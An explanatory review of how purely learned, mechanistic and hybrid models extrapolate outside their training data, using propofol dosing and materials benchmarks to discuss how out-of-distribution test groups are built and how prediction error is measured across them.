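# Extrapolation of learned models beyond their training covariates: test groups, error measures, and how purely learned, mechanistic and hybrid models fail

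## Training covariates, extrapolation and the three kinds of model

In statistics and machine learning, extrapolation is prediction for kinds of cases that the training data could not have contained. Model builders usually test a model on cases held out at random from the same pool as the training data, so the score measures error on cases of the same kind. But people rarely use a model only on cases from that pool. For example, a hospital might apply a dosing rule to patients older than those in the study behind it, or a hydrologist might use a river model to predict a flood larger than any on record.

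An anaesthetist chooses a dose of propofol, the most widely used intravenous anaesthetic, to bring the drug's concentration in the brain to a target, and the right dose differs from patient to patient. In *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026) trained dosing models on simulated treatments of real hospital patients. They first removed everyone over 60 and everyone with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by squared height in metres) above 30, the usual threshold for obesity. Suppose such a model scores well on held-out patients and a clinician then uses it for an obese 75-year-old. What can the clinician conclude about this patient from the test score?

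The score alone doesn't show how well the model would predict for the 75-year-old, because every case behind it was a person of 60 or younger who was not obese. A good score may suggest that the model has the physiology roughly right, but applying that to the 75-year-old requires a further assumption about how age and body fat affect the drug. There are reasons to be careful with that assumption. *The Impact of Age on Propofol Requirement for Inducing Loss of Consciousness*, a study of surgical patients aged 45 and over, found that the dose needed for loss of consciousness falls with age, and recommended a further reduction especially from 75 on. *An Integrated Population Pharmacokinetic Meta-Analysis of Propofol* pooled 94 people aged 9 to 79, some of them morbidly obese, and found that clearance (the rate at which the body clears blood of the drug) rises with body weight, and first rises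 and then falls with age. A model fitted only to ages at which clearance is still rising would have no information about the later fall.

### Support, interpolation and extrapolation

A covariate is an input that describes the case to be predicted, such as age, weight or sex. The training distribution, p_train(x), is the probability distribution that the covariates x of the training cases come from, and its support is the region of covariate values that it can produce. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define the support more precisely as the set of points for which every open neighbourhood has positive probability. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define interpolation as inference about the outcome at a point inside the support, and extrapolation as inference at a point outside it.

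Whether a patient lies within the training support depends on the combination of their covariate values. A training set might include slim 75-year-olds and obese 40-year-olds but no obese 75-year-olds. An obese 75-year-old is then outside the support, even though their age and weight are each within the range of the training data.

Some researchers instead define extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) mention this alternative in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, though they use the definition by support themselves. If a trial gave only doses of 1 and 50 units, a dose of 20 would be inside the hull but outside the support, so only the definition by support would count it as extrapolation. That definition has the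 advantage that it reflects what the data can establish, since the trial never observed the effect of a dose of 20. However, the support has to be estimated from a finite sample, and Pfister and Bühlmann note that this is hard when there are several covariates. Test designers therefore use stated rules such as "over 60".

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of covariates and outcomes factors into p(x), which describes who turns up, and p(y given x), which describes what happens to them. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, set out the two standard ways in which it can change between training and use:

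- covariate shift: p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), while p(y given x) stays the same;
- concept shift: p_train(y given x) ≠ p_test(y given x).

Covariate shift occurs, for example, when a hospital treats more 55-year-olds than the training hospital did, but the drug acts in the same way. This involves no extrapolation, because the training data also included 55-year-olds. Concept shift occurs when patients with the same recorded characteristics have a different outlook than before. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives revised treatment protocols as an example. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), which deals with cancer recurrence, adds differences in standards of care between centres and in how common unrecorded factors, such as genomic alterations, are. Both kinds of shift can happen together,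 and a remedy designed for one of them will not then be enough.

Calling the obese 75-year-old a case of covariate shift assumes that propofol obeys the same biology in everyone. The training data can't test this, because they offer no p(y given x) at age 75 to compare with anything. Chen and Xia show formally that a conditional probability is unique only up to sets that have probability zero under the training distribution, so outside the support one can give it any value without contradicting an observation. The claim that the relation stays the same can therefore be tested only inside the support. Pfister and Bühlmann note that the covariate-shift assumption is enough for prediction only if the support of the test cases lies within that of the training cases, and that otherwise predictions "can be arbitrarily wrong". Their own framework posits a rule that assigns a distribution of outcomes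 to every x, observed or not. That matches common sense, since there surely is a fact about how propofol acts in obese 75-year-olds, even though the training data don't contain it.

### A dose never tried

The same problem arises when the treatment takes a new value. Pfister and Bühlmann consider the dose-response curve, which gives the average outcome if everyone received dose t. Even if doses are assigned at random, which removes confounding by hidden factors that influence both dose and outcome, the data identify the curve only at doses in the support. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) reaches the same result for what it calls support-extending interventions, because two causal models can agree on the entire observed distribution but have different causal functions outside its support.

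In dosing, the two gaps tend to occur together. The doses that Meir and colleagues consider for a patient depend on weight and age, so changing the patients also changes the doses. They argue more generally that predicting the result of an intervention always involves a distribution shift, because the aim is to predict what would happen under treatments other than the ones people received.

### One drug, three models

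The simplest case in pharmacology is a single dose d, injected into the blood and gradually eliminated. The concentration C starts at d/V, where V is the volume in which the drug spreads. We still have to specify how fast C falls.

**The mechanistic model** takes that from theory. Elimination is proportional to the amount present:

dC/dt = −kC, and therefore C(t) = (d/V)·e^(−kt).

Little more than k has to be estimated from the data. *Low-dimensional neural ODEs and their application in pharmacokinetics* (Bräm, Nahum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which k is 0.1 and V is 2, in arbitrary units. A dose of 1 then produces an initial concentration of 0.5, which halves every 6.9 units of time. A dose of 20 produces exactly 20 times the concentration at every moment, because the equation makes concentration proportional to dose.

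Mechanistic models also extrapolate, through the formulas that relate k and V to patient covariates. The propofol model that Meir and colleagues use as their mechanistic baseline has three compartments instead of one, but covariates still enter through its parameters. Its developers fitted it to 24 healthy adults, using linear formulas for covariate effects and an equation for lean body mass that becomes inaccurate at high BMI. These formulas are less reliable for the obese 75-year-old, even though the differential equations may be sound.

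**The purely learned model** gets the whole relation from data. Its usual ingredient is a neural network, a function made of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, whose weights a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, introduced the version closest to the drug equation. A neural ODE replaces the right-hand side with a network f:

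dC/dt = f(C, t).

To make a prediction, a numerical solver starts from the initial concentration, gets the rate of change from the network, moves a small step forward in time, and repeats. Training compares the resulting curve with the measurements and adjusts the weights. This set-up doesn't require the concentration to fall, or even to stay above zero. Bräm and colleagues trained a neural ODE on data from a dose of 1 and ran it at a dose of 20, where it predicted negative concentrations. When they trained it on doses of 1 and 50, its predictions for doses of 5, 10, 20 and 35 matched the true curves very well.

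The second result is consistent with the definition by support, even though none of those four doses was given in training, because this network takes concentration and time as its inputs. After a dose of 50, the concentration starts at 25 and passes through every lower value as it falls, so a run that starts at 10 meets only concentrations that the training curves had already covered. After a dose of 1, by contrast, the training concentrations never went above 0.5. Whether a case counts as extrapolation depends on the model's input variables, so it is useful to check them before labelling a new dose as inside or outside the support.

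The other learned model common in this field is the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which handles sequences one step at a time. At each step it combines the new input with a memory m carried over from the step before. As Jeanselme and colleagues explain, simpler networks of this type struggle with long histories because the influence of early events on training fades as the steps accumulate. The LSTM adds a separate long-term memory with the update

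m_t = f_t·m_(t−1) + i_t·m′_t,

where m′_t is the candidate new content and the "gates" f_t and i_t, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes, set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new content to add. No differential equation appears anywhere. Inside the training distribution this can work well: Xu, Ruan and Jiang (2026), in *From time-series deep learning to physics-constrained population pharmacokinetics*, cite an LSTM-based model of the antipsychotic olanzapine whose error was 5% below that of a standard population model, though without a confidence interval on the difference.

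**The hybrid model** keeps the known equation and adds a network g, the learned correction:

dC/dt = −kC + g(C, x).

Setting g to zero gives the mechanistic model. Removing −kC gives a neural ODE, as *Curriculum Multiple Shooting for Robust Training of Neural and Universal Differential Equations* (2026) points out for the general form. The literature also calls hybrid models universal differential equations or grey-box models. They differ in where they use the network. Bräm and colleagues keep −kC for elimination and use networks to model the unknown absorption of a swallowed drug, while Meir and colleagues add corrections to both the drug's natural course in the body and the effect of the infusion.

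### Why data alone cannot fix an extrapolation

Two possible laws of elimination for the drug above differ only at concentrations above 0.5. Under the first, the rate is −0.1C at every concentration. Under the second, the rate stays constant at −0.05 above 0.5, as it might if the body were already removing the drug as fast as it could. An experimenter who gives only doses of 1 never sees a concentration above 0.5, so the two laws predict exactly the same curve. A dose of 20 starts at a concentration of 10, which takes 6.9 units of time to fall by half under the first law and 100 under the second.

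More patients at a dose of 1 would not help, and neither would better instruments. Any function that fits the data can be changed arbitrarily outside the support without affecting its predictions or its score on the training cases or on held-out cases from the same distribution, because all of those cases lie inside the support. Even unlimited data would determine the function only inside the support. Pfister and Bühlmann call extrapolation "impossible without additional extrapolation assumptions". Interpolation also needs assumptions, such as smoothness, but held-out cases can expose a bad one.

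Real data are noisy and finite, which makes the problem worse, but differences between repeated fits give a partial warning. In *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, Loman and Baker (2025) fit the same hybrid model 100 to 200 times from different random starting weights and keep only the fits that match the data at least as well as the true parameters do. If the learned functions differ, the data did not determine them. Loman and Baker caution that similar functions may only mean that the network or the training procedure never reached the alternatives. In the simulations of *Engression* (2023), ordinary regression fits spread out widely past the training support, which at least shows the uncertainty there. Fits that agree in that region could simply share the same bias.

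So every model that returns a number for the 75-year-old relies on an assumption, whether or not anyone chose it. Pfister and Bühlmann sort the options into a fixed formula that holds everywhere, a property such as monotonicity or periodicity that carries over from inside the support, and a known mechanism. They propose an assumption of the second kind, that the slope of the function outside the support stays within the range of slopes inside it. Suppose clearance changes by between −0.2 and +0.1 units per year of age up to 60. Under their assumption, clearance at 75 must lie between 3 units below and 1.5 units above its value at 60. This interval seems a real improvement on the single number most models return, but it can be wrong if the assumption fails, for example if clearance begins to fall steeply at 62.

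The mechanistic equation assumes that elimination stays proportional to concentration at any concentration. This is often reasonable, but Bräm and colleagues note that monoclonal antibodies often do not behave this way. A neural network's assumption depends on its architecture and training and is harder to inspect. The hybrid makes two assumptions, one for each part, and the data may not determine how much of the elimination each part should account for. For example, a model with k = 0.1 and no correction is the same function inside the support as one with k = 0.05 and a correction of −0.05C. Beyond the support, the first continues at the full rate, while the second continues at half that rate plus whatever the network outputs.

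The argument for hybrids is that a sound equation should still constrain most of the prediction where the network has no training data. Xu and colleagues, reviewing work on drug concentrations from 2019 to 2026, conclude that built-in mechanism consistently improves extrapolation, with modest gains over well-tuned standard models inside the training distribution. They also warn that several prominent results come from preprints or simulated data. Testing the claim requires cases outside the training support with known outcomes, and a rule for how far outside they should lie. It also requires an error measure that allows a fair comparison between patients who need different doses, such as a 40-year-old and a 75-year-old. When a hybrid loses accuracy more slowly than a neural network, we need to find out whether its equation is right or its correction happened to stay small. Advantages found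 in a simulator also need checking in real settings, such as among patients at another hospital, on a river in flood, or in record heat.

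## How the in-distribution, out-of-distribution and extreme test groups are drawn

Researchers measure how well a model extrapolates by comparing its error on at least two groups of cases. The in-distribution group consists of held-out cases from the same distribution as the training cases. The out-of-distribution (OOD) group consists of cases that fall outside that distribution under a stated rule, and an extreme OOD group consists of cases that meet a stricter rule. The choice of rule matters because, under some rules, a model can handle the OOD cases by interpolation.

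### Thresholds on covariates

The simplest rule sets a limit on one or more covariates. Meir and colleagues started with 12,155 hospital patients who had received propofol and set aside a random 25% for testing. They used the older or obese patients whom they had removed from training only as test cases. Their OOD group is "age above 60 or BMI above 30", and their extreme OOD group is "age above 60 and BMI above 30". The two limits divide the patients into four cells:

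| | BMI 30 or below | BMI above 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Age 60 or below | training and in-distribution test | OOD |
| Age above 60 | OOD | OOD and extreme OOD |

The last cell belongs to both groups, since a patient who exceeds both limits also exceeds at least one. Suppose a model's average error is 12% for patients who exceed exactly one limit and 30% for patients who exceed both, and that patients who exceed both make up 30% of the OOD group. The average error for the OOD group is then 17.4%. The gap between the two groups is 12.6 points, which understates the 18-point difference between exceeding one limit and exceeding both. A tester can avoid this by removing the joint cell from the OOD group, so that it contains only patients who exceed exactly one limit.

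Reporting all four cells is more informative still, because the two single-limit cells show whether age or body fat causes the errors. The joint cell needs its own measurement, since the errors from two changes don't simply add up. Li, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems*, trained networks to predict how heat spreads through a material. The squared error of their own model, as a fraction of the variance of the true solution, was 0.004 when only the material's properties varied, 0.078 when only the conditions at its edges varied, and 0.362 when both did. The joint error was therefore more than four times the sum of the other two. For a second equation, which describes a substance carried along by a flow, the joint error was 0.080, less than the sum of the separate errors, 0.060 and 0.056. These networks had trained on the same kinds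 of variation, so the results measure how hard the joint problem is to learn rather than how well the networks extrapolate. Still, there seems to be no reason to expect errors to combine more simply outside the training data.

Thresholds are easy to state and to repeat in another dataset, but they can put a 61-year-old and a 95-year-old in the same group, even though the 61-year-old is almost the same age as some of the training patients. Thresholds also miss patients whose values are individually ordinary but unusual in combination.

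### Distance from the training data

A distance measures how far each test case lies from the training data. For the nearest-neighbour distance, the tester first converts every covariate to z-scores (the number of standard deviations from the training mean), so that covariates in different units count equally. The tester then computes the distance from the test case to every training case and keeps the smallest. To choose a cutoff, one can compute the distance from each training case to its nearest other training case, and call a test case out-of-distribution if its distance is larger than, say, 95% of those distances.

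If coverage is measured by the distance to the nearest training patient, a single outlier can make the whole region around that patient look well covered. Testers therefore often measure the distance to a neighbour further away. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a benchmark for spotting unusual materials, uses the 20th and 50th nearest neighbours. Another problem is that the distance weights every covariate equally, including any that have no effect on the outcome.

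The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the covariates vary together. If μ is the mean of the training covariates and Σ their covariance matrix, the distance D of a case x is given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For two covariates with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose body weight and lean body mass have a correlation of 0.8 among the training patients. A heavy, muscular patient has z-scores of (1.5, 1.5), which gives D² = 0.9/0.36 = 2.5 and a distance of about 1.6. Another patient is just as heavy but has little muscle, with z-scores of (1.5, −1.5), which gives D² = 8.1/0.36 = 22.5 and a distance of about 4.7.

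Each of these values alone is ordinary, since about 13% of a normally distributed population lies at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. But if the two covariates are jointly normal, about 29% of training patients are at least as far from the center of the joint distribution as the first patient, and only about 1 in 77,000 are as far from it as the second. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the two z-scores has a standard deviation of only 0.63, and the second patient's difference is 3. No limit on weight alone or lean mass alone would have excluded the second patient without also excluding many ordinary patients.

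The Mahalanobis distance works well when the training data form a single oval cloud but can fail badly otherwise. For example, in a trial with equal numbers of patients on doses of 1 and 50 units, the mean dose is 25.5, so a dose of 25.5 has a distance of zero even though nobody received it. The nearest-neighbour distance would reveal the gap, which is a reason to compute both.

### The convex hull

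A case lies in the convex hull of the training set if it is a weighted average of training cases, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Checking this is a standard linear-programming problem and requires no cutoff. With two or three covariates the result is easy to interpret, except that the hull also covers any gaps inside the data.

The convex hull rule becomes unreliable with many covariates. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. As a rough guide, this threshold is about 50 training cases for 20 covariates and about 11 trillion for 100.

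They found the same pattern in real data. They used a trained network to represent each image in three standard collections by 512 numbers, then picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, between 90% and 95% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to between 21% and 52% with 20 numbers, and to between 0% and 14% with 30.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that in high dimensions, most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary. The outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a disc's area, but more than 99% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume. A new point in that outer shell of the ball will usually lie beyond the earlier ones.

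The test images came from the same collections as the training images, and networks classify such images well. So if extrapolation means predicting outside the convex hull of the training data, nearly all successful prediction from high-dimensional data is extrapolation, and the term no longer distinguishes safe cases from risky ones. Balestriero and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for geometrical definitions that better match actual performance. Defining extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution avoids this problem, because a held-out case from that distribution lies inside the support however many covariates there are.

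Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the result depends on the space in which the hull is computed. Data that vary in only a few ways can lie on a curved surface in a high-dimensional space, and a point between two others on a curve lies off the straight line joining them. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to flatten this surface and found that four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve the original network's accuracy. Most test images lay inside the hull in the flattened space. However, the share inside the hull had no obvious relation to accuracy, while closeness to training images did. The two papers disagree on whether networks interpolate, but both give reasons not to use the hull of the raw inputs to judge whether a prediction is safe. That hull is still a reasonable test when there are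 only a handful of patient covariates.

### Similarity scores from a trained model

Testers can also train a separate model to judge similarity. This is often a classifier, usually logistic regression, that tells the original patients from those of another hospital, and its estimated probability serves as each patient's score. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* that such a classifier learns whatever separates the two datasets, which may not be how closely a patient resembles the original ones. In their simulation with two covariates, the classifier sometimes rated points farther from the original data as more similar to it. Testers must also retrain it for every new hospital, which requires access to the original patients' records.

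They propose an autoencoder instead, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. They train it only on original patients, preferably on some whom the prediction model didn't use. Because it learns their typical combinations of values, it reconstructs unfamiliar combinations poorly, so the reconstruction error measures dissimilarity. A new patient counts as OOD if their error is above the 90th percentile of the original patients' errors, and as "ID-like", meaning similar to the original data, if it is below. This cutoff would also class a tenth of the original patients as OOD, so a hospital where 10% of patients are OOD may have patients no different from the original ones.

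Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested this on 10,693 patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They fitted a model to data from four hospitals, used it to predict death within 30 days at the fifth, and repeated this with each hospital left out in turn. They measured error with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The score was markedly worse for the OOD patients at all five hospitals.

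An ordinary test at Hospital 4 suggested that the model transferred poorly, but most or all of the gap disappeared when Azizmalayeri and colleagues reweighted the patients to resemble the original ones. They also divided the patients into tenths by similarity and found that error rose gradually, then sharply in the least similar tenth. The numbers are small, however, as about 78 of the hospital's 2,005 patients died, an average of 8 per tenth. Unusual patients may also be sicker, and the Brier score tends to be higher where deaths are more common. A second measure, of how well the model ranked patients by risk, also differed between the ID-like and OOD groups, which makes it less likely that the death rate explains everything.

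The weighted death rate at Hospital 5 was 2.8%, still clearly below the 3.4% at the other hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same covariates may have had a different risk of death at Hospital 5. That would be concept shift, which no score based on covariates alone can detect.

Scores based on a prediction model's internal representation have performed worse. Yu and colleagues tested 15 such scores on networks that predict the properties of materials, across 264 combinations of property, network and grouping rule. They measured how often a score ranked a random out-of-distribution material as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, where 0.5 is chance. The best score averaged 0.531. Even a classifier trained on the correct group labels averaged only 0.543, although it came close to 1 in some combinations. In many cases, then, the network's representation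 had lost the information that distinguished the new materials. To judge whether a case is unusual, testers should check its covariates as well as the network's representation of it.

### Leaving out a hospital, a cluster or a period

A label already in the data, such as the hospital, can often define the groups. The tester removes one hospital, fits the model to the rest, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. This resembles using a model at a new site, and it includes concept shift, which thresholds and distances do not capture. But the tester does not choose how far the new cases lie from the old ones, and the distance may be small. At the five Dutch hospitals, mean age ranged only from 78.5 to 80.0 years and mean BMI from 26.5 to 27.7. The share of patients with fairly severe heart failure symptoms varied more, from 34% to 65%, but every hospital had many patients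 with and without them. Most of these differences look like covariate shift inside the support of the training data.

Where no natural label exists, an algorithm can group similar cases into clusters, and the tester can leave one cluster at a time out of training. The result depends on how the algorithm represents the cases. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) warns that clustering by a material's overall composition and structure can leave materials in the training set whose local arrangements of atoms resemble those in the test set. Because the networks in question work from those local arrangements, the test may be easier than it looks. The paper proposes clustering by the surroundings of individual atoms instead.

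Splitting by period means training on earlier years and testing on later ones. This matches how people use forecasts, but the later period may contain nothing more extreme than the earlier one. So hydrologists sometimes split by how rare a flood is, and weather researchers pick out record-breaking events, although both rules select cases by their outcome.

### Ranges in a simulated system

In a simulation, the tester can choose the ranges. Before turning to propofol, Meir and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated pendulum made of a cylinder. For training, they drew its mass from 3.5 to 4 kg, its length from 4 to 4.5 metres and its starting angle from −0.2 to 0.2 radians, and applied a constant twisting force of between 10 and 12 units. The OOD test used forces of 12.5, 13 and 13.5 and kept everything else the same, so any extra error had to come from the change in force.

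The tester has to decide whether to shift the parameters, the starting conditions or the intervention, which can have different effects. A pendulum that starts at an ordinary angle may still swing to angles that never occurred in training if the force on it is larger than in training. Checking the whole simulated path, and not just the starting point, helps to find these unfamiliar states.

Simulation provides the true outcome for every case, and as many cases as the tester can compute. However, the same equations generate the training and test cases, so p(y given x) stays the same by design. A good result therefore shows that the model can handle new inputs to a known system, but not that real patients over 60 follow the simulator. Drawing each covariate independently from a fixed range also removes the correlations found in real data, so Meir and colleagues took their propofol patients'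 characteristics from hospital records.

### Building a ladder of severity

A single out-of-distribution group measures a model's error at only one distance from the training data. Two models may do equally well just outside the training data and very differently farther out, so it is better to build several groups at increasing distances.

Jha (2025), in *From Theory to Application*, gives a clear example with neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input and return another. In one problem, the input is a map of how easily heat passes through each part of a plate, and the output is the resulting map of temperature. Jha generated the input maps as

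m = α·e^w + β,

where w is a smooth random field. The training maps had α = 1 and β = 0. A nearer shifted group had β = 1, and a farther one had both β = 1 and α = 2. Two other problems concerned the stretching of elastic materials, one with a linear law and one with a nonlinear law called hyperelasticity. The table gives the mean relative error of three network designs on the heat problem and the hyperelastic one:

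| Problem and network | In-distribution | Nearer shift | Farther shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, DeepONet | 1.3% | 31.8% | 186.6% |
| Heat, PCANet | 0.9% | 34.1% | 202.9% |
| Heat, FNO | 0.6% | 13.5% | 136.1% |
| Hyperelastic, DeepONet | 0.03% | 14.0% | 52.7% |
| Hyperelastic, PCANet | 0.007% | 14.1% | 53.0% |
| Hyperelastic, FNO | 0.03% | 13.2% | 69.2% |

The models' ranking on the ordinary test did not predict their ranking under shift. On the hyperelastic problem, PCANet had by far the smallest in-distribution error but lost this advantage at the nearer shift. FNO was slightly ahead there and clearly the worst at the farther shift. A tester with only one OOD group could therefore have recommended either FNO or another model, depending on how far that group was from the training data.

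The example also shows why it can be hard to order test groups by severity. In the heat problem, the farther shift keeps the nearer change and adds another, so it is plausibly more severe. In the elastic problems, the nearer shift raises β from 1,000 to 1,500, while the farther one keeps β at 1,000 and raises α from 100 to 1,000. These are different kinds of shift, so the larger error in the farther group doesn't show how error grows as a single kind of shift increases.

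The other difficulty is how to define support. The random field w follows a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, so the training distribution could in principle produce maps like the shifted ones. These maps are therefore strictly inside its support, but they are so improbable that a finite training set is unlikely to contain anything similar. For distributions without limits, a practical rule has to treat regions of very low probability as outside the support.

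In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) turned images of handwritten digits into blocks of material in which the digit is stiffer than its background. They varied only the stiffness factor between groups. The training blocks had factors of 100 and 90, and the two test groups had factors of 75 and 50, with 2,000 blocks in each.

A similar series of test groups for patients could cover ages 61 to 65, 66 to 70, 71 to 75 and over 75, all with a BMI of 30 or below. A second series could raise BMI among people aged 60 or younger, and a third could raise both age and BMI. The groups shouldn't overlap, and the tester should fix their limits before seeing any errors, because someone who has seen the errors can easily choose limits that favour one model.

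Another way to form the steps is to divide patients by similarity score, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues did with tenths. Tenths are equal in size, but the least similar tenth at one hospital may be much closer to the original data than the least similar tenth at another. Fixed cutoffs taken from the original patients' scores are therefore better for comparing hospitals.

### Keeping the test cases separate

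A group is OOD only if its cases had no influence on the model. Keeping them out of the training set isn't enough, because developers also use data to choose the size of a network or decide when to stop training. If they pick the version that does best on patients over 60, those patients are no longer an OOD group. Steps before training can also let test cases influence the model. Azizmalayeri and colleagues prevented this at the Dutch hospitals by filling in missing values with a method fitted only to the training patients, with no data from the test hospital.

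Leakage can also happen when test cases closely resemble training cases. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, point out that a slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, so removing every cubic crystal from the training set leaves near-copies behind. Patients aged 60 and 61 are similarly close, and one patient may appear twice under different admissions. In river or weather records, the last day of the training period resembles the first day of the test period.

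A buffer between the training and test groups reduces this problem. The tester could train on patients aged 57 or younger and test on those over 63, leaving out everyone in between, or drop several weeks of data between the training and test periods. All of one person's records should be on the same side of the split. A buffer leaves less data and makes the test harder, so the description of the rule should include the buffer's width.

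The farther groups are usually the smallest, so their average errors are the least certain. Jha used 800 in-distribution cases and 100 for each shift. If errors varied equally within each group, the average error for a shifted group would be about 2.8 times as uncertain as the in-distribution average. Errors usually vary more under a shift, which widens the gap. Li, Rubungo and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 200 test cases. Even 200 may be too few for rare outcomes, since a group of that size would contain about six deaths at a death rate of 3%.

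### Whose training data define "outside"

A test group is often newer to some models than to others, although comparisons between models assume it is equally new to all of them. Meir and colleagues state that their OOD groups are outside the training data of the neural networks only. The mechanistic model was based on 24 adults aged 26 to 81, so a 75-year-old is outside the networks' age range but within the mechanistic model's, while the reverse may be true of a 22-year-old.

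The hybrid contains the mechanistic model, whose parameters are already based partly on data from people over 60, while the purely learned network was trained without any data from that age group. If the hybrid does better in the older group, the reason may therefore be the form of the equations, the extra data behind their parameters, or both. Twenty-four people is a small sample, but it may be enough to show that age matters.

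One remedy is to refit the mechanistic model using only patients aged 60 or younger with a BMI of 30 or below, then repeat the comparison. This would isolate the benefit of the equations. A clinician choosing between finished models might reasonably prefer the original comparison, since in practice the older data are available and there is no reason to discard them. In either case, the test report should give the covariate ranges of the data used to fit each model, including each part of a hybrid.

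### Does the group really require extrapolation?

Some test groups labelled out-of-distribution are easy to predict. Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran more than 700 tests on three large databases of materials. In each test they left one group out of training, such as every material that contains a certain element or has a certain crystal symmetry, and then predicted the formation energies of the materials in that group. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in formation energy that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. In one database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and a much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%.

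They then examined where the test materials lay relative to the training materials. In most of the tests, the training data covered the region around the test materials well, so the models only had to interpolate. In the tests with poor results, most of the test materials lay outside the region the training data covered. More training data or longer training helped little in these tests and sometimes made the predictions worse.

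An element absent from the training data can still fall within the range of a model's training inputs, depending on how the model represents elements. ALIGNN and the tree models represent an element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a missing element's values often lie between those of elements in the training data. A language model that received element names as words did worse in most of the tests. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were hard for all the models, apparently because their chemistry differs too much from that of the remaining elements.

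The cutoff of 0.95 is rather low, however. ALIGNN scored 0.996 on an ordinary random split, leaving 0.4% of the variation unexplained, while a model could pass at 0.95 with 5% unexplained. Some of the "good" results may therefore be considerably less accurate than those on a random split.

Yu and colleagues found a larger error on the OOD group than on the in-distribution group in only 153 of their 264 combinations. But they also cite earlier work in which splits by structure raised the error up to fivefold, so their result does not show that materials models extrapolate well in general.

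Before fitting any model, a tester can check whether the OOD group tests extrapolation by measuring how far each case lies from the training data, using the model's inputs, and reporting the share beyond a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is the typical distance between patients in the training data, and only 15% of patients at a left-out hospital exceed it. The average error for that hospital then mostly reflects interpolation, and the error for the 15% should be reported separately.

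## How error is measured and compared across the groups

To compare test groups, a tester has to summarize the errors in each group in a few numbers. This is difficult because the groups usually differ in more than their distance from the training data. For example, older patients need less propofol than younger ones, and a river carries more water in a wet year than in a dry one. Most error measures change with such differences even if the model predicts equally well in both groups.

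### The basic measures

Let y be the true value for a case, ŷ the model's prediction and n the number of cases in the group. The usual measures are:

- mean squared error, MSE = (1/n)·Σ(ŷ − y)², and its root, RMSE = √MSE, which has the same units as the outcome;
- signed percentage error, PE = 100·(ŷ − y)/y, whose mean or median measures bias, the tendency to predict too high or too low;
- absolute percentage error, APE = |PE|, with its mean (MAPE) and its median (MdAPE).

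Suppose a model recommends doses for five patients:

| Patient | Right dose (mg) | Model's dose (mg) | Squared error | PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 190 | 100 | −5% |
| 2 | 150 | 165 | 225 | +10% |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | 100 | +10% |
| 5 | 80 | 160 | 6,400 | +100% |

The mean squared error is 1,365 mg², so the root mean squared error is about 37 mg. The absolute percentage error has a mean of 25% and a median of 10%, and the signed percentage error has a mean of +23% and a median of +10%.

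Patient 5 would receive twice the right dose. This one patient accounts for 94% of the total squared error and raises the MAPE from about 6% to 25%, but the MdAPE would be 10% whether the model overdosed patient 5 by 10% or by 1,000%. A median describes the typical patient, which is often useful, but in an out-of-distribution group the tester is usually looking for the minority with very large errors. Meir and colleagues describe their summary of dose errors as a mean in the main text and as a median in the appendix, and the two can differ greatly, as this example shows. Means have a similar weakness when a group contains a small subgroup. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) describes a common concern in robustness research that strong average performance can mask fragile behaviour on minority groups.

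Some testers report the correlation between predictions and true values. Sheiner and Beal (1981), in *Some suggestions for measuring predictive performance*, argued that correlation describes performance poorly. For example, a model that always recommended twice the right dose would have a correlation of 1. They recommended reporting the mean squared error (MSE) together with the mean error. The MSE equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors, so the two figures show how much of the MSE comes from constant bias. In the table, the mean error is 19 mg, so bias accounts for 361 (19 squared) of the MSE of 1,365, and variance accounts for the rest.

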